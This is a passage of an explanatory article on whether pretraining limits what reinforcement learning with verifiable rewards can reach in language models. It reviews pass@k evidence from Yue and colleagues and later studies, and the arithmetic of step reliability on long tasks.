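# If pretraining limits what reinforcement learning can reach: consequences for AI forecasts and for AI alignment researchers

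## What it means for pretraining to limit reinforcement learning

Large language models are neural networks that produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train them in stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token in a very large body of mostly human-written text. The resulting base model can continue almost any document plausibly but has no particular tendency to be right. After a mathematics problem, it may write a sound solution, a faulty one, or more problems. In a later stage, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

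Researchers disagree about what reinforcement learning adds to a pretrained model. Some think it mainly makes the model do reliably what the base model could already do sometimes (elicitation), while others think it gives the model abilities the base model did not have at any practical number of attempts (creation). If elicitation is right, pretraining limits what reinforcement learning can reach, and gains from reinforcement learning should run out as fewer of the base model's unreliable abilities are left to improve. Forecasts of AI progress depend partly on which view is right, as do plans to have AI systems carry out alignment research, the work of making such systems act as their developers intend.

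The dispute became prominent when Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, reported that base models overtake their reinforcement-trained versions once both get enough attempts at each problem. As Yue and colleagues acknowledge, DeepSeekMath's developers had earlier seen a similar pattern on one model and two benchmarks. Later work is divided. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new skills, while *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) still treats the question as open.

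### How the training works

The argument concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program grades the model's answers. For mathematics, the program compares the model's final answer with a known one. For code, it runs unit tests, which check whether the code behaves as it should. An answer that passes gets a reward of 1, and any other gets 0. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces RLVR to two 2024 papers, DeepSeekMath and Tulu 3. The best-known demonstration came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek presented R1-Zero, a model it made by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model.

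In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common version of the method, the model writes a group of answers to the same problem. The algorithm takes each answer's reward, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely. If one answer in eight is correct, its result is about +2.6 and each wrong answer's is about −0.4, so the update strongly favours the correct answer.

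If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the problem contributes nothing to that round. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight will include at least one correct answer in about 8% of rounds, which is slow but workable. At a success rate of one in a billion, it would take about 125 million groups on average to get one correct answer. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies the central difficulty as the lack of signal from the problems that most need new ways of reasoning. According to the RLHF Book's *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, several sources suggest that reinforcement learning for reasoning became viable only with base models from about 2024 onwards, because it needed a minimum of ability to start from. The same arithmetic may explain this timing.

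All of a model's answers come from the same parameters, so training on problems it sometimes solves can also change its chances on problems it never solves. If this effect is large, reinforcement learning can gradually extend the model's abilities beyond those of the base model. If it is small, training only improves abilities the base model already had. Researchers have to run experiments to find out which happens, because it can't be deduced from how the training loop works.

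### Reliability and reach

The measure at the centre of the dispute is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a given problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the score on a benchmark is the average of this over its problems. At k = 1 the measure shows reliability. At large k it shows reach, the range of problems that the model can solve at all within the budget.

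In a hypothetical test of two problems, a base model solves each with probability 0.02 per attempt, while a trained model solves one with probability 0.9 and never solves the other. With a single attempt at each problem, the base model scores 2% on average and the trained model 45%. With more attempts, the trained model's score soon levels off at 50% because it cannot solve the second problem. The base model's score passes 50% at the 35th attempt and reaches about 99% by the 256th. The base model overtakes the trained model only because training removed the ability to solve the second problem.

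The number of attempts the base model needs to overtake the trained model depends on how weak the base model was. If it had solved each problem once in 10,000 attempts, it would have needed nearly 7,000 attempts to overtake, and an experiment that stopped at 1,024 would have shown the trained model far ahead throughout. A trained model's lead at a given number of attempts therefore doesn't prove that it has gained a new ability.

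A crossing also doesn't prove that the trained model knows less in every sense. Commenters on *Tsinghua paper does RL really incentivize reasoning capacity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that reinforcement learning makes a model's answers more alike. A weaker model with more varied answers can therefore win at large k even when the trained model's best reasoning is better than anything the base model produces. Pass@k also assumes that somebody can recognise the one good answer among hundreds of bad ones, which is easy with unit tests but hard with a research proposal. Yue and colleagues say they use it to find the boundary of a model's ability, not to measure its practical usefulness.

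### The optimum under a penalty for straying

Part of the case for elicitation is mathematical. Many developers add a penalty to reinforcement learning that grows as the trained model's distribution over answers departs from the base model's. The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio of the probabilities that the trained model and the base model give to the trained model's answers. Training then aims to maximise

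average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ base model)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution. The best possible distribution takes each answer's probability under the base model, multiplies it by exp(reward/β), and rescales the results to sum to one. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) gives the solution's ancestry in statistical physics and control theory, from which researchers on language models largely rediscovered it.

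With pass/fail rewards, as Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows, the solution reduces to a formula for the success rate. If the base model is correct with probability p, the optimum is correct with probability

p·exp(1/β) / (1 − p + p·exp(1/β))

This multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 when β = 0.1. A success rate of 0.01 (odds of 1 to 99) rises above 0.99 (odds of roughly 222 to 1). The same multiplier raises a success rate of 10^-9 to only about 2 in 100,000. So the same training objective makes a rare ability dependable but leaves an extremely rare one useless.

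The optimum also keeps the base model's proportions among correct answers. If one correct proof is ten times as likely as another under the base model, it is still ten times as likely at the optimum. As β shrinks towards zero, the optimum approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the base model with its wrong answers removed, so training in this limit is pure elicitation.

How much this limits real training depends on β. Halving β to 0.05 raises the success rate on the one-in-a-billion ability to about one in three. Yue and colleagues set the penalty's coefficient to 0.001 in one experiment. At that value, the multiplier has more than 400 digits, and the formula would permit near-certain success from almost any starting point. They used no penalty in most of their runs. In such training, the limit comes from the sampling loop rather than the penalty, because training has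 to come across a correct answer before it can reinforce it.

Real training also departs from the filtered model by making the model too narrow. Dymetman notes that without the penalty, a model that always repeats one correct answer scores as well as one that keeps the full variety of the base model's correct answers. With a weak penalty, a model that cannot represent the filtered distribution still drifts towards a few safe answers. He illustrates this with a tiny model that writes three-token sequences, where nine of the 27 possible sequences are correct. When reward dominated, the model put 99.6% of its probability on one correct sequence. Six of the nine had almost no probability, though the filtered model would have given them about half the total. He offers the mechanism as a qualitative prediction, with no formal guarantee for large models. *Toy models of initialisation effects on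 RL dynamics*, a LessWrong post, describes a related "rich-get-richer" effect, in which the rewarded action that starts out more likely tends to become dominant. Both effects would lower pass@k at large k while pass@1 rises.

### Three meanings of the limit

The claim that a base model limits reinforcement learning can mean any of three things, and much of the disagreement comes from switching between these meanings.

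People who say that pretraining limits reinforcement learning may mean that training can only reach answers the base model could already output. Taken literally, this excludes nothing, because a language model gives every token, and therefore every finite text, a probability above zero. The base model could output a proof of an unsolved theorem, but so could a program that picks tokens at random. Yue and colleagues estimate the chance of producing a correct answer by random picking at one in V^L, where V is the vocabulary size (about 30,000 tokens) and L is the length of the answer (over 200 tokens). That is less than one in 10^895. In this sense, it is true but uninformative to say that a trained model's answer "was already in the base model".

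People who say pretraining limits reinforcement learning may mean that the limit is what the base model outputs within a practical number of attempts. If the chance of a correct answer is one in 10,000 or 100,000, Yue and colleagues argue, reinforcement learning might find it with millions of samples, but at one in 10^10 or less it almost certainly won't. The limit therefore depends on how many attempts are allowed. For example, the team behind AceReason-Nemotron, a reinforcement-trained model, reported four problems from a 2024 mathematics competition that, in 64 samples, their model solved and its starting model did not. Yue and colleagues kept sampling the starting model, and it solved three of the four within 1,024 samples and the last after 5,120. What looked like a new ability at 64 attempts looked like one the starting model already had once it was given 5,120, which suggests that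 reinforcement learning had elicited the ability rather than created it.

The claim that pretraining limits reinforcement learning can also mean that the limit is what the base model's learned procedures can represent. A commenter on *Tsinghua paper does RL really incentivize reasoning capacity* gives the example of a network that has learned arithmetic. The network assigns a tiny probability to "duck" after "2 + 2 =", but its addition procedure never produces "duck", so the word appears only if the procedure has broken down. In this view, pretraining builds the procedures and reinforcement learning only adjusts them, so no amount of training can reach an answer that none of them could produce. Another commenter replied that pass@k measurements cannot show this. Training reinforces whatever reasoning earned a reward, and the changed model then generates the samples for the next round. Over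 many rounds, the model could move well away from what the original procedures were likely to produce.

The practical meaning matters most because practical reach determines whether training gets any signal from a problem, and how many times we would have to sample the base model to get the same result. Experimenters can also measure it. A limit on learned procedures would be more severe, but it is still a hypothesis about the inside of the network, and evidence for it has to come from measuring practical reach. Practical reach on a single step is a poor guide to practical reach on a long task, because small failure rates compound over many steps.

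### The study by Yue and colleagues

Yue and colleagues measured practical reach before and after RLVR. For mathematics, they compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, using Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with up to 32 billion parameters, and Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B. They used benchmarks ranging from school arithmetic (GSM8K) to competition problems (AIME24, the 30 problems of a 2024 American contest). They tested coding on LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, and trained a vision-language model on geometry to test mathematics with pictures. They sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem on the hardest sets and typically 128 on the easier ones.

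The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models caught up as k rose, usually when k was in the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative reasoning problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored roughly nine points higher than its trained version at k = 128. On AIME24, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. On one section of LiveCodeBench, the trained model solved 20 problems, including one that the base model did not solve.

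To see whether the choice of algorithm mattered, the team trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with six of them (PPO, GRPO, Reinforce++, RLOO, ReMax and DAPO) on 2,000 problems from the olympiad collection Omni-MATH. The differences were small. They also followed GRPO over 450 training steps, with these results in per cent on problems outside the training set:

| | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
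|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Reliability rises and reach falls, as expected if training elicits existing abilities. But the early part of the table is less clear-cut than the claim by Yue and colleagues, on the project's web page, that base models catch up "without exception". On MATH500, a benchmark from outside the training collection, all six algorithms were still ahead of the base model at k = 256 in the main comparison, by 0.2 to 1.2 points. Those margins mean little with scores so near the ceiling, and the curves might still cross at a larger k. Reach also fell mostly after step 150. From then on, pass@1 rose from 26.1 to 42.5 on the training problems but by only about three points on the held-out Omni-MATH problems. That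 looks at least partly like overfitting to a small set of problems, which is a fault of the training run and may not be one of reinforcement learning in general.

When k is large, a model can reach the right answer by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed problems that the base model could sometimes answer without any reasoning, which left 18. They then read the successful solutions to the hardest of these, where average accuracy was below 5%. The base model had answered seven of the hardest problems. Five had at least one valid chain of reasoning, and one was ambiguous. The trained model had answered six, four of them with at least one valid chain. These numbers are tiny, but the coding results support them, because guessing is very unlikely to produce code that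 passes a set of unit tests.

Yue and colleagues also used perplexity to test how well the base model predicts the trained model's reasoning. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, and a lower value means better prediction. For two AIME24 problems, they took 16 answers from each model and computed the base model's perplexity on all of them. The trained model's answers fell in the lower part of the range for the base model's own answers, so they were, if anything, more predictable to the base model than its own. Yue and colleagues conclude that the reasoning paths were already in the base model. The test supports this only weakly, because two problems are very few and an average over tokens can hide the ones that matter. Suppose a solution of 1,000 tokens depends on a single choice that the base model would make one time in 10,000. That choice raises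 the perplexity of the whole solution by less than 1%.

Loss of variety explains some of the result, but apparently not all of it. The team raised the trained model's sampling temperature, which makes output more random, until its answers varied as much as the base model's. This slightly improved its performance at large k, but it still did worse than the base model.

Distillation, in which a model learns from the written reasoning of a stronger one, gave a different result. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that DeepSeek had trained on the reasoning of its much larger R1 stayed well above the base model along the whole pass@k curve. So a model of this size can hold abilities beyond its base model's reach. The base model lacked a source of correct reasoning to learn from, and R1's text supplied solutions that the base model would rarely or never have found by sampling. This fits the sampling explanation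 of the limit and is evidence against the idea that the network had no capacity left.

Yue and colleagues claim less than readers often assume. They say their paper does not show that reinforcement learning cannot take reasoning beyond the base model, and they allow that larger models and more training data could change the outcome. In a talk at NeurIPS 2025, where the paper was a runner-up for best paper, they added a preliminary check on Magistral-medium, a stronger model that its developers trained purely with RLVR, and said the pattern held there too. They still described their conclusion as a limit of "current RLVR in the open-source community". Their explanation is that a language model has vastly more possible moves than a Go program and must rely on its pretraining to find any reward at all, so it seldom tries anything that its pretraining makes unlikely. The amount of exploration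 may matter, since the model's reach improved slightly when the team had it write 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8. The base model still eventually overtook it, and Yue and colleagues left open whether training on a larger scale would reverse that.

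## When reinforcement learning goes beyond the base model in experiments

Yue and colleagues left open whether other training conditions would let reinforcement learning extend a model's reach. Later experiments varied those conditions. In some, experimenters got much of the benefit of reinforcement learning from the base model alone. In others, trained models solved problems that the base model failed at every attempt. The results differ mostly because the experimenters chose different tasks and allowed different numbers of attempts. On tasks that pretraining covered well, reinforcement learning mostly makes existing abilities reliable. It can extend a model's reach to slightly harder tasks, but it does little for tasks far beyond the pretraining data unless the model has other help.

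### Tasks the base model can already solve

A direct way to test elicitation is to give the base model more attempts at the problems that training fixed. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters. They found 29 GSM8K problems that the trained model got right but the base model got wrong when it always chose its most likely next token. The base model solved 91% of these problems within 16 random attempts and all 29 within 64. A single random attempt succeeded 23.5% of the time on average, so training made the model reliable on problems it could already solve about one time in four. The set contained no problems that a base model solves only once in 10,000 attempts, so the result is not evidence about them.

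Part of the improvement came from better formatting rather than better mathematics. In another experiment, on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Du and colleagues scored each answer both strictly, requiring the right number in the right format, and leniently, requiring only the right number. Strict accuracy rose from 5.0% to 17.5% as the share of correctly formatted answers rose from 9.2% to 53.3%, but lenient accuracy changed much less. The team then used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's internal activity into interpretable features, and found that training had mostly strengthened features related to formatting, such as breaks between steps. Adding these features to the untrained model's activity raised its strict accuracy to 19.2%, slightly above the trained model's. Other researchers who grade only a final answer in a set format could mistake this kind of gain for better reasoning,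 including in studies that report creation.

In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tried to get the benefit of reinforcement learning without training. If training only sharpens the base model's distribution, sampling from the base model in a better way should have the same effect. Their method raises the probability of each whole answer to a power α and rescales the results. With α = 4, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

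Sampling from the power distribution differs from lowering the sampling temperature, which sharpens each next-token choice separately. Suppose opening A leads to one solution that has probability 0.4, while opening B leads to three solutions that each have probability 0.2. With α = 2, low-temperature sampling makes B more likely, because 0.6² is greater than 0.4². The power distribution makes A more likely, because 0.4² is greater than three times 0.2². It therefore gives more weight to an opening with one likely continuation than to an opening with several unlikely ones.

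Nobody can sample directly from the power distribution because that would require adding up the probabilities of all possible answers. Karan and Du's program approximates it by writing an answer in blocks, repeatedly picking a random position and rewriting the text from there. It keeps or rejects each new version according to its probability under the base model, without using rewards or correct answers. On Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, Karan and Du report single-answer scores that nearly match GRPO's on MATH500 and exceed GRPO's on some tasks outside GRPO's training domain, such as the coding problems in HumanEval. Because the program uses only the base model, these scores are strong evidence for elicitation on those benchmarks.

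Power sampling did much less well when *What RL Brings to Reasoning* tested it on harder problems. The paper trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, with GRPO and measured how much of the gain could be recovered without the trained model. On MATH500, power sampling raised pass@1 from 71.1% to 73.5%, while training raised it to 84.4%. On AIME 2024 and 2025, power sampling scored 9.6% and 13.8%, against about 23% for the trained model in both years. Power sampling also left 22.4% of AIME answers unfinished, compared with 12.2% under ordinary sampling. Some of the shortfall may therefore come from the sampler, which has to approximate its target over thousands of tokens, and a better sampler might recover more.

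In another test, the team let the base model write but used the trained model's most likely token wherever the two models' first choices differed, which was at about 4% of positions. On 120 AIME problems, these substitutions raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Making the base model start every answer with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, raised its score to 13.2% with no other changes. The trained model also often writes "Wait" before checking its work, but inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule cut the base model's score to 4.5%, because the benefit depends on making the right choice at the right point.

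So the base model can write nearly all of a good solution. It is less clear whether it already prefers the right choice at the remaining points. Using the base model's own most likely token there, after the same opening, brought the score to only 14.7%. With 256 attempts, though, the base model solved about as many problems as the trained model (61.6% and 61.4%).

### Tasks just beyond the pretraining data

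The web is full of school and competition mathematics, so nobody outside a developer knows how much of a benchmark a base model has already seen. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by controlling all the training data. They trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens of synthetic word problems. Each problem describes linked quantities, such as the number of animals in each part of a zoo, and its difficulty is the number of arithmetic operations it requires. Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. They then ran GRPO on 200,000 samples from one of four difficulty ranges. They counted an answer as correct only if every intermediate step was right, so a lucky guess was very unlikely to count.

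On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. This is weak evidence for elicitation, because the base model's pass@128 was already close to the maximum. The results on harder problems are more informative. When Zhang and colleagues trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model sometimes solved, pass@128 rose on those problems. It also rose on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which were not in that training run and the base model almost never solved. The gains reached 42%. Training on problems that were already easy, or on problems with 17 to 20 operations, did not produce comparable gains.

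Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning creates new ability only when pretraining has left room for improvement and the training problems lie at the model's "edge of competence", where it succeeds occasionally. Of these experiments, theirs gives the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can create ability, because the researchers knew exactly what pretraining contained. The new ability consisted of longer chains of familiar operations. This counts as creation at the level of whole problems, but the individual operations may only have become more reliable, which could count as elicitation.

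In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) started reinforcement learning before pretraining had finished, when the model had more room to improve. They pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens and saved copies along the way. Reinforcement learning on the copy saved after 4 billion tokens raised GSM8K pass@1 from about 2% to about 18%, and pass@32 also rose. When they first used supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate written solutions, pass@32 rose during fine-tuning and then fell slightly during reinforcement learning, while pass@1 kept rising. They conclude that the loss of reach in other studies comes from this earlier fine-tuning, not from reinforcement learning itself.

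Training directly from a base model can't be the whole explanation. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* did the same, and its trained model still lost its lead over the base model by 256 attempts. At 64 attempts, the trained model was more than eight points ahead. If the evaluation had stopped at 32 attempts, as Bansal and colleagues' did, it would have shown the model improving in both reliability and reach.

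The early copies could also have learned a lot more from ordinary training. From about 10 billion tokens onwards, direct reinforcement learning only matched fine-tuning on one written solution per problem at pass@8 and pass@32. Fine-tuning on all the available solutions, about 23 per problem, did better than either. Matching a modest set of worked solutions without using any is useful, but it does not show that reinforcement learning can do better than training on human-written data.

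### Problems that give no signal

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested how much pretraining data from a setting a model needs before reinforcement learning can improve its performance there. They pretrained models on problems with up to 20 operations in one setting and varying amounts of two-operation problems from a second setting. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally. When the second setting made up none or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the model did not learn to solve problems in that setting. At 1%, it did, even for problems with 20 operations. The model had already learned to handle long problems in the first setting, but it needed some exposure to the second before reinforcement learning could extend that ability to it.

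Bansal and colleagues found a similar dependence with real mathematics problems. Direct reinforcement learning worked less well on the harder MATH problems than on GSM8K. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical and reasoning text to pretraining increased the gain from reinforcement learning much more than enlarging the model from 1 billion to 4 billion parameters did. The larger model started from a higher score but did not improve more. Across their runs, a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally meant a higher one afterwards. Sampling more answers per problem during training did not change the final result.

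Between pretraining and reinforcement learning, developers can train a model on material that pretraining didn't cover. In this stage, called mid-training, the model still predicts text, but the text resembles the tasks used later in reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues found that, with the same total computation, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on their hardest problems. If a model had mid-training, an ability that seems to come from reinforcement learning may partly come from that earlier stage.

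Worked solutions can also make problems that a model can't solve usable for reinforcement learning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* describes a method that combines the two in three rounds. In each round, the researchers sample up to 256 answers per problem to find the problems that the model rarely or never solves. A teacher model writes solutions to between 20 and 43 of these problems, and the model trains on those solutions before GRPO starts. The researchers tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. Their method raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points, while plain RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points.

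Counting each model separately, there were 538 cases in which a base model failed to solve a problem within 256 attempts, and models trained with the new method solved 226 of these. The trained models also failed in 38 cases where the base models had succeeded, so the number of unsolved cases fell only to 350. Results for plain RLVR also varied widely around their average. Pass@256 rose by 24 points for Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025 and fell by 18 points for Llama-3.1-8B on MATH500.

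This study supports a weaker claim than its title suggests. It compares only the base model, plain RLVR and the full method, so it doesn't separate the effect of the teacher's solutions from that of reinforcement learning. Some starting scores also look too low. Qwen3-8B solved 12% of the AIME 2025 problems within 256 attempts. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Qwen3-8B-Base solved 68% of the AIME problems from 2022 to 2025 within the same number of attempts. Different prompts or output limits could explain some of that gap. If so, part of the reported gain may come from better use of the test format.

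### Longer training and longer tasks

Most of the runs that showed elicitation were short, so some researchers argue that creation needs longer training. Du and colleagues cite *ProRL* (2025) as evidence that prolonged reinforcement learning can expand a model's reach. In their own experiment, they restarted training after it seemed to have levelled off and continued for 2,000 steps. Lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so the gain wasn't just better formatting. But this score measures single attempts, so greater reliability could account for the whole gain.

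In Yue and colleagues' run, the range of problems the model could solve shrank as it trained longer on the same 2,000 problems. Whether longer training helps may depend on whether it keeps supplying problems near the limit of the model's ability. Once the model reliably solves most of its training problems, further training improves it little and can make its answers less varied.

The curriculum study reselected its problems in each round, so it gives some indication of how far repeated training can extend what a model can solve. It tracked how many of 1,948 training problems stayed unsolved within 256 attempts. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the number fell from 113 to 41 after the first round and then rose to 43 and 45. Qwen2.5-7B went from 61 to 49, 46 and 51. Only Qwen3-8B improved in every round, from 88 to 71, 58 and 48. The other two models mostly stopped improving after the first round,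 even with new help from the teacher.

Reinforcement learning may have more room to create new abilities in tasks that involve tools. *KARL* (2026), from the AI research group at the software company Databricks, describes an agent that answers questions by searching a collection of documents. It writes a query, reads the results and repeats, sometimes for more than 100 steps. When its history becomes too long, the agent summarizes it. The Databricks team started from GLM 4.5 Air, an openly released model that could already use tools, so their comparison is not with a raw base model.

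The team trained one version of the agent to write biomedical reports and graded the reports on the facts they contained. Because these scores are not pass or fail, the team used max@k, the best score among k attempts. After three rounds of training, the agent's average best score from two attempts was higher than the starting model's from 16. Training raised max@k at every k the team tested, which pure sharpening would not do if 16 attempts were enough to show the best the starting model could do.

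A second version learned to identify a person or thing from many clues scattered across documents. The team left out of training the practice questions that the starting model had failed in all 16 attempts. After training, the second version solved 37.2% of these questions at least once. It also learned to write better summaries. When it wrote the summaries and the starting model still did the searching, accuracy rose from 0.44 to 0.54. On the same kind of question, a version trained on both tasks searched more widely, retrieving 37% more distinct documents than the starting model over the same number of queries. A better early choice changes what the model reads later, so modest improvements in several skills can together produce an answer that sampling or any single improvement would rarely produce.

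### How the number of attempts changes the verdict

The main weakness of the *KARL* result is the limit of 16 attempts per question. If a model fails K independent attempts at a question, its true success rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/K), at 95% confidence. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* gives this bound for 256 attempts, where it is about 1.2%, but for 16 attempts it is 17%. A model that solves a question 5% of the time has a 44% chance of failing all 16 attempts, and a 56% chance of succeeding at least once if it is retested without further training. Some of the questions that the trained agent newly solved would therefore probably have gone from unsolved to solved without training, and ordinary elicitation could account for many of the others.

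The same calculation applies to the other studies. The last column of the table gives the highest success rate that is still plausible when every attempt fails.

| Study | Starting model | Largest k compared | Result at that k | Hidden success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What RL Brings to Reasoning* | Qwen3-4B-Base | 256 | Trained and base models level | 1.2% |
| *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* | Five models, 7–8 billion parameters | 256 | −0.5 points with plain RLVR, +9.8 with teacher solutions | 1.2% |
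| Zhang and colleagues | 100 million parameters, synthetic data | 128 | No gain on covered tasks, up to 42% beyond them | 2.3% |
| Bansal and colleagues | 1 billion parameters, early copies | 32 | Gain without prior fine-tuning, slight loss after it | 8.9% |
| *KARL* | GLM 4.5 Air | 16 | Gain | 17% |

The two studies with the smallest k report gains in reach that might have disappeared with more attempts per problem. Zhang and colleagues' synthetic problems provide stronger evidence of creation, but even there, a base model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts would usually appear unable to solve it. None of these experiments is a strong test of creation in the strict sense.

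Loss of variety can also hide part of what a trained model has learned. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, the base model started 16 answers to a problem in 15.6 different ways on average, and the trained model in 3.2. The hybrid that took 4% of its tokens from the trained model averaged 9.7 different openings. With 256 attempts, it solved 67.5% of the AIME problems, about six points more than either model alone. Its lead over the trained model is statistically clear, but its lead over the base model could be due to chance. The trained model's pass@256 therefore understated how useful its choices were when the base model supplied some variety.

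### What a forecaster can assume

Apart from the *KARL* agent, the systems in these later experiments had at most 8 billion parameters, while Yue and colleagues tested models with up to 32 billion in their main comparisons. Bansal and colleagues call it essential future work to test at frontier scale, on models as large as the most capable ones. Outside researchers seldom have access to the base models of such systems, so they cannot easily compare the models before and after reinforcement learning.

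The difference in scale could favour either view. A larger base model has usually learned more from its pretraining data, so it should solve more problems at least occasionally. Reinforcement learning then has more to elicit, but it also gets a signal on harder problems, which might let it extend the model's reach further. Frontier developers can also train on long tasks with software tools. Pretraining covers such tasks thinly because people rarely write them down in full, and thin coverage is one of the conditions under which Zhang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning created new abilities.

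A forecaster can reasonably expect reinforcement learning to improve reliability on many tasks that a base model solves at least once in a few hundred attempts. It is also likely to extend the model's abilities to slightly longer or harder tasks if developers keep finding problems at the edge of what the model can do. It would be unsafe to assume that reinforcement learning alone will produce abilities that have almost no foundation in pretraining. How far repeated small extensions can go is unknown, and the curriculum results suggest that they can stall early.

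A frontier developer could reduce the uncertainty by finding tasks that its model solves only after reinforcement learning and sampling the base model on them thousands of times. For short mathematics problems, this would take fairly little compute. For tasks that take an agent hours, thousands of attempts would take far more, and the developer would first have to get the base model to use the tools at all.

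## How reliable steps add up to long tasks

A model that does each step of a long task unreliably will almost never finish the whole task. So even if reinforcement learning only makes the steps reliable, it can take a model from almost never completing a task to usually completing it. Thomas Kwa made this point in a 2025 LessWrong post about *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, listing it among the study's limitations.

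### Twenty steps in a row

In Kwa's example, a task needs 20 correct steps in a row, and the base model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others. Its chance of completing the task is 0.5^20, or about one in a million. Even in 1,024 attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is only about 0.1%. If training raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the model completes the task 36% of the time. At 99% per step, that rises to 82%.

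Every step in this example was well within the base model's reach, since eight attempts at a step with a 50% success rate include at least one success 99.6% of the time. But the base model could not do the whole task in any practical number of attempts. An experimenter who sampled single steps would therefore call the improvement elicitation, while one who sampled whole tasks would call the result of the same training run creation.

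Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, ask how long a task can get before the success rate falls to a chosen level s. If each step succeeds with probability p, a task of H steps succeeds with probability p^H. Setting this equal to s gives

H = ln s / ln p

With s = 0.5, this is the number of steps that a model completes half the time:

| Success rate per step | Steps completed half the time | Success rate on 20 steps |
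|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | one in a million |
| 80% | about 3 | 1.2% |
| 95% | about 13 | 36% |
| 99% | about 69 | 82% |
| 99.9% | about 693 | 98% |

When errors are rare, the length of task a model can complete half the time is roughly 0.69 divided by its error rate per step. Improving step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% therefore makes that length ten times longer, though it raises the score on a test of single steps by less than one percentage point. In 2025, Sinha and colleagues measured how many numbers a model could look up and add in one go with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432. For 80% accuracy the constant is about 0.22 instead of 0.69, so those lengths correspond to about one error in 10,000 steps and one in 2,000, a difference of 0.04 percentage points.

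### Getting a training signal from a long task

The arithmetic shows what reliable steps would achieve, but training still has to make them reliable. If a program grades only the finished task, Kwa's base model would succeed so rarely that training would have almost nothing to reinforce. With attempts in groups of eight, only about one group in 131,000 would contain a success.

Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* argues that a pass/fail grade carries at most one bit of information per attempt, however many tokens the model wrote. On long tasks, that can be less than one bit per million tokens. A grade carries a full bit only when success and failure are equally likely. If one attempt in a million succeeds, a grade carries about 0.00002 bits on average, while separate grades on 20 steps that each succeed half the time would carry 20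 bits in total.

Developers can get around this by starting with shorter tasks. The same base model completes a five-step task about 3% of the time, so about 22% of groups of eight attempts include a success. Suppose training on five-step tasks raises the success rate on each step to 80%. The model then completes the 20-step task about 1.2% of the time, and about 9% of groups include a success, which is enough to start training on the long task directly. This works only if what the model learns on short tasks carries over to long ones. Zhang and colleagues found that training on problems with 11 to 14 operations improved results on problems with 15 to 20.

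### Errors that spread and errors that get corrected

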